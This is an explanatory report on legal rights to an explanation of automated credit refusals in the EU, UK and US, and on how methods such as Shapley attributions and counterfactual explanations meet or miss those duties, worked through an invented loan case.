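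It is harder to say whether anyone can use Article 86 now. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, which are in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Article 113, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. Judging by Article 113 alone, the right has applied since August 2026.

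Article 111(2) may remove most of the effect of Article 86's right to an explanation. As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. Read literally, this means the right would currently cover no one, because every system now in use entered service before December 2027. A bank using a credit model today would owe no explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027, unless the model were significantly redesigned. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and they must comply by 2 August 2030.

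The literal reading seems stronger, because the article exempts operators from "this Regulation" as a whole. But a court might conclude that legislators did not mean to take away an individual's right to an explanation, since the recital that explains the exemption is mostly about products and about letting companies keep selling an existing design without new certification. Before the amendment passed, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* pointed out the gap that Article 111 and the delay would together create.

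The postponement also delays Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system formally has that status yet. It delays Article 26(11) too, which requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner expect many people to learn about the system only through that notice. An applicant could still invoke Article 86 today, but a private lender would have good grounds for refusing.

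### Consumer credit in the EU and automated decisions in the UK

The new Consumer Credit Directive is likely to be more useful to most people refused a loan in the EU. EU countries have had to apply national laws based on it since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so the lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The applicant can ask for a person at the lender to explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and request a review. Like Article 86, Article 18(8) requires the explanation to be clear but does not expressly require it to be accurate. Article 86 applies only where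 other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably matter less for consumer loans than for mortgages, jobs and benefits.

The directive also limits what lenders may consider, so applicants can check an explanation against those limits. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. An applicant who learns that a lender counted their social media contacts would have grounds to object, even without knowing how many points the contacts added.

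In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. They let organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means more freely, although restrictions remain where the decision uses sensitive data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

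Article 22C does not specify what "information about" a decision must include. A bare statement that a computer refused an application would hardly help anyone contest the refusal, but the article does not expressly require the factors, the logic or a counterfactual. People in the UK can still request meaningful information about the logic through their right of access. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting that right, but they do not have to follow it because the UK has left the EU.

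### Principal reasons in US credit law

The main US duty, the adverse action notice, is older than any of these and applies whether or not a computer was involved. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with details in Regulation B. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

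The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered" or scored. A lender that relied on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, even if the reason's connection to repayment would be unclear to the applicant. These rules require explanations to be faithful, and they predate modern explainable AI.

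The requirement is also modest. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender in the invented case could therefore truthfully list the applicant's four problems without revealing how credit history and card utilisation combined, or that paying down the cards would have been enough. When a model uses dozens of factors, the lender must also choose which ones to list, and Regulation B permits more than one method of choosing.

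A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit report. The lender must identify the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score. Employers who reject someone because of a background report must also provide notices, but no general federal law requires them to say why an algorithm rejected a candidate. Government agencies that cut off public benefits must give reasons under due process rules.

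The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explained how these requirements applied to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from the agency's sample form if that was not the actual reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

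The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, neither of which contains an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused an applicant still cannot write an accurate notice. But lenders and applicants no longer have an explicit statement from the regulator that the lender is responsible for solving this problem.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026: removing the "effects test", narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants and restricting credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. None of the three affects the duty to give reasons.

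The end of the effects test limits what an applicant can do with the reasons. Under this test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking factor that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even without intending to discriminate. An applicant can still find out that such a factor counted, but Regulation B no longer supports an objection to its effect. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points out that the test had been in Regulation B since 1977 and that the CFPB's new position contradicts decades of court and agency decisions.

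### US state laws

Minnesota's privacy law goes further than any of the federal rules because it covers how people could get a different decision. Since 31 July 2025, people there have been able to question the result when an organisation uses automated profiling to make a significant decision about them. The organisation must tell them why the profiling led to that decision. If feasible, it must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future, which comes close to a statutory right to recourse. People can also review the data behind the decision and, if the data was wrong, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Connecticut added a related right to question profiling, effective July 2026.

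From 1 January 2027, regulations under California's privacy law will require businesses to answer questions about automated decisions. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring and lending. When a person asks, the business must give them information about the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case. But the Minnesota and California laws both exempt much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, so they will not cover many loan refusals.

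Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how far and in what way an AI system contributed. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act to the end of June 2026 so that they could try again. The 2024 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to what an applicant in Colorado can now claim.

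### The duties compared

None of these laws entitles the affected person to a full account of the model's internal computation, and the Court of Justice held that a description of every step would not be an adequate explanation. A decision-maker may still need to study the computation to be sure its simpler explanation is true. The laws also don't clearly require a justification, although people in the studies described earlier often asked for one. In the table below, "not specified" means the law's wording neither requires nor rules out that kind of explanation.

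| Duty | Factors that counted | What would have changed the result | Internal computation | Justification | General description | Must it be true of what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, the data used and how | May be enough for a credit profile | No | Not specified | Yes, the procedure and principles | Yes, "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the main elements | Not specified | No | Not specified | Only the system's role | Not stated |
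| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Probably, as part of explaining the assessment | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes, the logic and risks | Not stated |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not stated |
| US Regulation B | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No | No | No | Yes, for the factors listed |
| Minnesota privacy law | Yes, the reason for the result | Yes, if feasible | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not stated |
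| California regulations, from January 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes, the logic and use of the output | Not stated |

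## Explanations that rank the factors behind a decision

Before a US lender writes an adverse action notice, it has to work out how much each factor contributed to the model's score. Feature attribution methods do this. The best-known ones use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort among its participants.

### Dividing a score among the factors

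Ranking the factors is easy if a model simply adds up separate points for each one. It is harder when factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. In the invented loan case, a short credit history and high card utilisation add 4 points when they occur together but none when either occurs alone, so it isn't obvious how many of the 4 points to assign to each.

The method begins with a reference applicant, usually someone the lender would approve. In this example, the reference applicant can be a person with none of the four problems, who scores 0. The refused applicant scores 9.5, so there are 9.5 points to divide.

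The next step is to switch the factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, and record how much the score rises each time. If credit history goes first, it adds nothing, because utilisation is still low. Utilisation goes next and adds 4 points, then the delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. If utilisation had gone before history, the 4 points would have gone to history instead.

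Shapley's solution is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Four factors can switch in 24 orders. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order. History adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after utilisation and 0 in the other half, so it averages 2, as does utilisation. The shares are therefore 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.5.

For a model with n factors, the general formula is:

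share of factor k = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term f(S) is the score of a hypothetical person who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k, and the second is the amount k adds once those factors have switched. Credit history adds 4 when S contains utilisation and nothing otherwise. The fractions for the sets that contain utilisation add up to one half, so the sum for credit history is 2.

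Shapley proved that his rule for dividing a total among participants is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable participants receive equal shares. Baseline Shapley applies the rule by comparing the applicant with a single reference applicant. The popular method SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) instead compares the applicant with an average over many people.

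A lender that gave two reasons for this refusal would name the delinquency and the inquiries, which have the largest shares. But the table shows that correcting only one of them would not get the applicant the loan.

| Factor | Shapley share | Score if the applicant corrected only this factor | Result (limit of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | Refused |
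| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |
| High card utilisation | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |

Correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but real models can have hundreds of factors.

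Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, or both. An applicant with both would still face the penalty after correcting one, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither, and the notice might omit the main cause of the refusal.

### Choices behind an adverse action notice

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Baseline Shapley to write adverse action notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, using simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of default from ten factors and refused anyone whose estimate was above 25%. They then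 calculated how much each factor contributed to the difference between a refused applicant and a reference applicant, and gave the factors that contributed most as the reasons for refusal.

One refused applicant had an estimated default probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The age of their oldest credit account made up 59.5% of the difference, and inquiries in the past year made up 31.2%. For a second applicant, with a default probability of 85.8%, the largest shares came from two measures of overdue debt (31.3% and 28.9%), followed by credit age (26.5%) and a third measure of overdue debt (16.6%). A notice listing the top two reasons for this applicant would in effect give overdue debt twice and leave out credit age.

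To avoid this, Nair and colleagues group closely related factors and switch each group as a whole. Overdue debt then accounts for 75.7% of the second applicant's difference and credit age for 30.2%. These add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted in their favour. Grouping also avoids creating impossible applicants. If the factors are switched separately, the model has to score someone with two accounts overdue in the past six months but none in the past twelve. No real customer could have that record, so the model's score for it is unreliable.

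The lender has to choose the groups, and its choice can change the reasons. If the lender in the invented case treated history and utilisation as one factor, that factor would have a share of 4 and come first. The Wells Fargo procedure would probably keep them apart because they measure different things. A group is also less specific than a single factor. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, a lender can't tell from a large share for revolving credit whether to name high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit. Lenders also can't just add up the members' shares to get the group's share, because the two can differ.

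The choice of reference applicant matters as much. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including a person with very good values on every factor, a person at the median, and the approved profile closest to the refused applicant. In the invented case, one of the closest approved profiles is identical to the applicant except for low card utilisation. It scores 5.5, and utilisation accounts for the whole 4-point difference. The delinquency and the inquiries account for none of it, because the reference applicant has them too. But a profile that differs only in having a long credit history is just as close, and using it would make credit history the only reason.

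Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval, because a notice should show refused applicants where they fell short of it. One example in the official commentary on Regulation B also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its demonstration used one with a default probability far below the 25% limit. Since the commentary also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, two lenders using the same model could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

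### Three measures of faithfulness

The simplest check on a list of shares is whether they add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Shapley shares always do when calculated correctly, so this check can catch the lender's arithmetic errors but not a poor choice of reference applicant.

Researchers have proposed many other measures of how faithful an attribution is. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common ones. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for application x, and R is the set of factors the explanation names.

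- Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Here I is a change to the application and φ is the list of shares. The measure compares the change in score that the shares predict with the change that actually happens. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). This is the amount the score falls when every factor except the named ones takes the reference applicant's value. Lower is better, because a small fall means that the named factors were nearly enough to produce the score.
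- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). This is the amount the score falls when only the named factors take the reference applicant's values. Higher is better, because a large fall means that the score depended on them.

We can apply all three to the loan refusal. The table compares the Shapley shares with two other ways of assigning points. One gives each factor the number of points the score would fall if only that factor were corrected. The other switches the factors in a single order, with utilisation before history. We calculate infidelity here by changing one factor at a time.

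| How the points are assigned | History, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | Two reasons named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley average | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Correcting one factor at a time | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilisation | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| One order only | 4, 0, 3, 2.5 | History, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

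Each measure ranks a different list first. The list made by correcting one factor at a time has a perfect infidelity score, although its points add up to 13.5 instead of 9.5. The Shapley list has the best sufficiency, and the single-order list has the best comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues built a similar four-factor model to prove that such reversals can happen, but the loan example shows that even a very simple scoring rule can produce them.

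Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Or they might share a general idea that is too incomplete to settle what to measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. They rewrite eight measures in a common form and show that all of them test an explanation against the model's scores on altered inputs. The measures differ in which inputs they alter, what they count as a good result and how they combine the results.

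On this view, an explanation can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone has decided what it means. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on those two factors, or that they were enough for a refusal. In the invented case, both statements are strictly false. Without the two factors the score would be 4, so the lender would have approved the loan, but the two factors alone give only 5.5, which is also below the limit. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate but doesn't specify which of these meanings applies.

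The argument is persuasive for the eight measures, but it doesn't cover faithfulness in general. Only measures that use the model's scores fit the common form, so it is unsurprising that they share a standard. The paper leaves open whether a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, which is a different idea of faithfulness.

A lender should therefore choose a measure that suits the purpose of the notice and explain its choice. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purposes of adverse action notices conflict. Splitting joint effects avoids counting the same points twice, but naming the factors whose correction would matter most is better for helping applicants find errors and improve their position. They do not propose a rule for resolving this conflict. Until regulators choose one, a lender can truthfully report that its explanations scored well on a recognised measure,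 even if they would have scored badly on another.

### What a list of factors reveals about the model

Even if the applicant receives all four shares and trusts them completely, they cannot tell whether paying down their credit cards would get them the loan. The lender's actual model adds 4 points when history and utilisation are both bad. A different model might add 2 points for each separately. Both models give this applicant 9.5 points and produce shares of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. Paying down the cards would lower the score to 5.5 under the actual model, which is enough for approval, but only to 7.5 under the other, which is not.

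*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of ambiguity into a general test. The test starts with a set of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The applicant's score rules out the models that would have given a different score, and the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative if the score and explanation together leave a less complex set of models than the score alone.

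They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random noise. Take n random applicants and toss a coin for each, recording heads as +1 and tails as −1. Then find the model in the set whose scores best match the coin tosses, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions. The formula for this quantity, called Rademacher complexity, is:

Rₙ(F) = average of the maximum, over all models f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

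Here F is the set of models, xᵢ is an applicant and σᵢ is the result of that applicant's coin toss. If F contains a matching model for every possible pattern of tosses, knowing that the lender's model is in F doesn't help us predict how the lender would treat those applicants. An explanation that leaves the complexity unchanged doesn't improve our predictions, even if it rules out a few models.

This definition excludes some explanations that are faithful but useless. For example, an explanation that only repeats the applicant's score is true of the model but rules nothing out. How common types of explanation fare under the definition depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

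| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Any decision tree, however deep | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Gradient (how the score responds to a tiny change in each factor) | Any smooth function | The slopes have a known limit and cannot change too quickly |
| A counterfactual that gives one changed application with a different result | Any decision tree or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth |
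| A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that alters the result | Neither of these | The model is any decision tree or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is the most relevant to credit, because lenders often use models built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups through a series of tests on their factors, and everyone in a group gets the same score. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for hypothetical people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every factor is a precise quantity, a random sample of other people will almost certainly include no one who does. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of them in a tiny group with any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values, so those values reveal nothing about how the model would score the others.

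A guaranteed smallest change is more informative because it covers every smaller change to the application, none of which would alter the result. But Günther and colleagues note that the software in actual use doesn't guarantee this and only searches for a nearby application with a different result. Lenders could also make other explanations informative by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity, or by guaranteeing that the explanation would be nearly the same for similar applicants. The theorem requires such guarantees to be true but doesn't give the applicant a way to check them.

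The theorem's proofs treat explanations as exact, which strengthens the negative results, since approximate explanations should do no better. But the proofs also assume that the inputs vary continuously. Credit files contain many counts, such as the number of missed payments, and applicants often share the same count, so the argument about SHAP does not carry over directly to such data. It also does not cover the invented case, where every factor is either present or absent. And since every real tree has a maximum depth, the negative result in practice concerns a recipient who doesn't know that maximum.

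The test is also only pass or fail, so an explanation that passes might reveal very little. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to measure how much an explanation reveals.

An explanation can accurately describe one decision and still reveal nothing about any other, so the theorem does not show that uninformative explanations are false. For models that add up a separate curve for each factor, SHAP correctly calculates how much each factor moved an applicant's score away from the average. It still fails the theorem's test if the curves can be arbitrarily complex.

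Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is all a local explanation needs to do. They reply that explanation methods work by testing the model on other inputs, so a good explanation should reveal something about how the model behaves on them. They find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. That claim goes further than their mathematics supports, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision's main elements and does not mention other cases. Their argument is stronger when an applicant wants to act on the explanation. Someone deciding whether to pay down their credit cards needs to know how the model would score a different application, and the four shares don't show that.

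### Tests on US credit data

Explanation tools might still work well on lenders' models, whatever the theory implies about the worst case. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, for FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre. They trained models to predict credit card default from the records of a national credit agency. Two were complex models that used 652 factors: a large set of decision trees and a neural network. The other two were a logistic regression (a weighted sum of factors converted into a probability) and a small neural network, which were simpler and used 44 factors.

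The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones each listed four factors behind every refusal. Some used SHAP and others used LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around one applicant with a simple weighted sum and takes the importance of each factor from its weight.

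In one test, the researchers found the other applicant who most resembled the refused person on the four named factors, and checked whether the model would approve that applicant. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should rarely do so. In the other test, they improved the four factors where possible and checked whether the model would approve the refused person. The SHAP figures below are for the tools that named the four factors with the largest harmful effects.

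| Model and method | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models, four random factors | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, four random factors | 27% | 2% |

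On the complex models, SHAP did much better than chance and LIME did only slightly better. Part of the gap may be because two of the three LIME tools picked the factors with the largest effects in either direction, so they could name something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the test that used similar applicants, but LIME did better in the test where the researchers changed the factors. These tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively, so measures of faithfulness can conflict on real credit data as well as in constructed examples.

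Good tools also gave different answers. When Blattner and colleagues compared pairs of these better SHAP tools on the same complex model and applicant, the tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four factors. Much of the difference involved closely related factors, and grouping them into 14 broad categories raised the overlap to 2.25. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of only 0.3 factors.

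The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes per person, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the large set of decision trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which worked for only 36%. One tool's suggestions worked for 98% of applicants on that model, but they averaged 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes suggested for each of these two models were also unrealistic, because they were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of data. For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes included none of the four factors the same company had given as reasons for refusing them.

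These results may understate what lenders could achieve. The sample included many people far above the 10% limit. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers could compare tools only with each other and with chance. The credit agency also hid the names of some factors, so the study couldn't test the last step of writing a notice, translating technical factors into reasons a person can understand.

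### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin's alternative is to avoid these tools by using a model that people can read. The FinRegLab data seem at first to show that this would make predictions noticeably less accurate. On the 0.5-to-1 ranking scale described earlier, the large set of decision trees scored 0.871, the complex neural network 0.860, and the logistic regression 0.820. Given one person who will default and one who won't, the decision trees would rank the defaulter as riskier about 87% of the time, and the logistic regression 82%.

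But besides being harder to read, the complex models had almost fifteen times as many factors as the logistic regression, and the researchers tuned them more thoroughly. The small neural network, which is no easier to read than the large one, scored only 0.802 with the logistic regression's 44 factors. This suggests that much of the gap came from the data and the tuning.

The companies' own models are better evidence that a lender can simplify without losing much. One company used only 20 factors and a method designed to be easier to interpret. Blattner and colleagues don't reveal which score belongs to which company, but the lowest of the six companies' scores was 0.844, so the 20-factor model scored at most 0.027 below the best model in the study. The company did not disclose its method, so it is unclear whether an outsider could interpret the model.

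Lenders can also make a complex model easier to explain without making it fully readable. Nair and colleagues constrained their neural network so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower an applicant's estimated risk. On new data, the constrained network scored 0.797, slightly above the 0.787 of an unconstrained one. But the researchers had simulated the data to mimic the patterns that credit experts expect, which would favour a model with those patterns built in.

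This evidence and the small gaps in the benchmark results described earlier suggest that a readable credit model usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none. Neither supports losses as large as the 10 or 20 percentage points that the citizens' juries considered, although their figures were on a different scale. Even a small loss can matter to a lender with millions of customers, and to the people whom a less accurate model wrongly refuses.

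Even with a readable model, a lender must also choose the reasons to give in a notice. The lender in the invented case has such a model and would still have to decide how to divide the 4 points between history and utilisation. In a model with no interactions, each factor's share is the difference between the applicant's points and the reference applicant's points, though the lender would still have to choose the reference. But if the lender published the model, applicants could calculate what would happen if they paid down their cards.

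## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

A lender can use a counterfactual explanation to tell an applicant whether paying down their credit cards would have got them the loan, and it doesn't have to publish its model to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give one for any automated decision on request. In the paper's example, a lender tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000.

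### Finding the nearest approved application

The method searches for the application that is most like the real one but gets a different result. When developers train a model, a program adjusts the model's settings until its outputs fit past data. Wachter and colleagues keep the settings fixed and use the same kind of program to adjust the application instead. It looks for the altered application x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

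λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application and y′ is the score the applicant needs, so the first term penalizes missing the target. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real application x and the altered one. The weight λ determines how much a miss matters compared with distance. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target, because with a low λ it could return an application that barely differs from the original and still fails.

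The distance needs a common scale for pounds, years and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over every factor k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value on that factor and the median value, so a factor that varies widely across the population counts as easy to change. Summing absolute differences rather than squared ones also favours answers that change only a few factors.

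The choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual is nearest. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When they used unscaled squared differences, the nearest counterfactual for one student raised a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the formula above, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

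In the invented loan case, each problem is either present or absent. If most people lack a problem, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the lender needs another scale. Suppose the lender counts each corrected problem as a distance of 1 and aims for a score of 5.5, just under the limit of 6.

| Problems corrected | New score | (Score − 5.5)² | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
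| None | 9.5 | 16 | 0 | Refused |
| Short credit history | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | Approved |
| High card utilisation | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | Approved |
| Past delinquency | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 7 | 2.25 | 1 | Refused |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 2.25 | 2 | Approved |

For any λ above 1/16, correcting either the history or the utilisation gives the smallest total. A true counterfactual therefore mentions one of these, while the notice based on Shapley shares, which was also true, listed the delinquency and the inquiries.

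### Why lay people and courts like the form

A counterfactual compares what happened with what could have happened instead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that this matches how people naturally reason about cause and effect. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to achieve a better outcome.

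A counterfactual can also fit in one sentence, even if the model has millions of settings. It doesn't reveal the lender's formula or any other customer's data, which helps explain why the EU's highest court suggested this form for credit profiles. Barocas and colleagues point out that it also appeals to lenders, because they can keep a complex model, protect their trade secrets and generate the explanations automatically.

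Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future. A counterfactual can help someone contest a decision by pointing to an error. An applicant who earns £50,000 and reads that £45,000 would have been enough knows to dispute the income figure. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which proves that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

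A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in a decision, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Barocas and colleagues warn that a method designed to find the easiest change could lead people to believe that the outcome was in their control when it depended mainly on a characteristic such as race.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

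The lender in the invented case could truthfully tell the applicant that any of three changes would have been enough: a longer credit history, lower card utilisation, or no delinquency and no recent inquiries. The formula gives the first two the same total, so the lender has to choose between them. It ranks the third lower because that change involves two corrections and overshoots the target score, but this ranking depends on a distance scale and a target that the lender chose.

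Real distance measures involve similar decisions. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of extra income equivalent to another year in a job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard it would be for that person to earn more or wait another year. A change that is easy for one applicant may be impossible for another.

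The lender can also use this choice for its own benefit. A credit decision includes an interest rate as well as an approval or denial, and the change that would get someone an expensive loan may differ from the one that would get them a cheap loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could describe the change that leads to whichever loan earns it the most. The applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible.

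People also don't necessarily want the nearest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which standard measures such as distance matched people's preferences poorly. In later interviews, 43 people chose between two ways to get a loan approved. A model built to reflect how people choose predicted the preferred option 84% of the time, a 34% improvement on measures such as distance. This suggests that people's preferences are fairly regular, so lenders could take them into account.

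### Explanation and recourse

A counterfactual can be true without giving the applicant any recourse. "You would have got the loan with no delinquency and no recent inquiries" explains the invented refusal accurately, but the applicant cannot undo a late payment. Software that ignores this can suggest changes that nobody could make. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) describe a counterfactual for a German credit applicant that involved changing the person's age. When they made age unchangeable and favoured fewer changes, their method suggested a smaller loan over a shorter period.

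Even when a change is possible, people can't alter one factor at a time. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant needs a higher income. Moving to a better-paid job would also reset their length of employment, which might lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise would improve both factors, so a smaller increase in income might be enough. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats factors as independent. They argue that this is reasonable for checking an application for errors, and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain.

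In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measure recourse separately from importance. A factor's responsiveness score is the probability that a person can get the result they want by changing that factor. In the invented case, the delinquency and the inquiries both score zero, because correcting either alone still leads to a refusal. Card utilisation scores 1 if the applicant can afford to pay down the cards. A notice that lists the two largest Shapley shares therefore gives what Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse". They found that standard practice in consumer lending can produce such reasons. Their method also identifies people who could not alter their result by any change available to them, and who would otherwise waste effort trying.

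A counterfactual explanation may lose its advantage over other explanations when no change is possible. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart homes, found that in such cases counterfactual and ordinary causal explanations differed only in their wording.

A change that gets the loan approved may not leave the applicant better off. The invented applicant could lower their card utilisation by moving the debt to a personal loan from another lender. They would owe as much as before and might be no more likely to repay, but their score would fall to 5.5. If many people did this, low utilisation would become a weaker sign that a borrower will repay, and a lender that retrained its model on the new data might start refusing them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this effect mathematically. It finds that advice can stop working because people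 follow it, if the factors they change do not cause the outcome the model predicts. It recommends suggesting changes only to factors that do.

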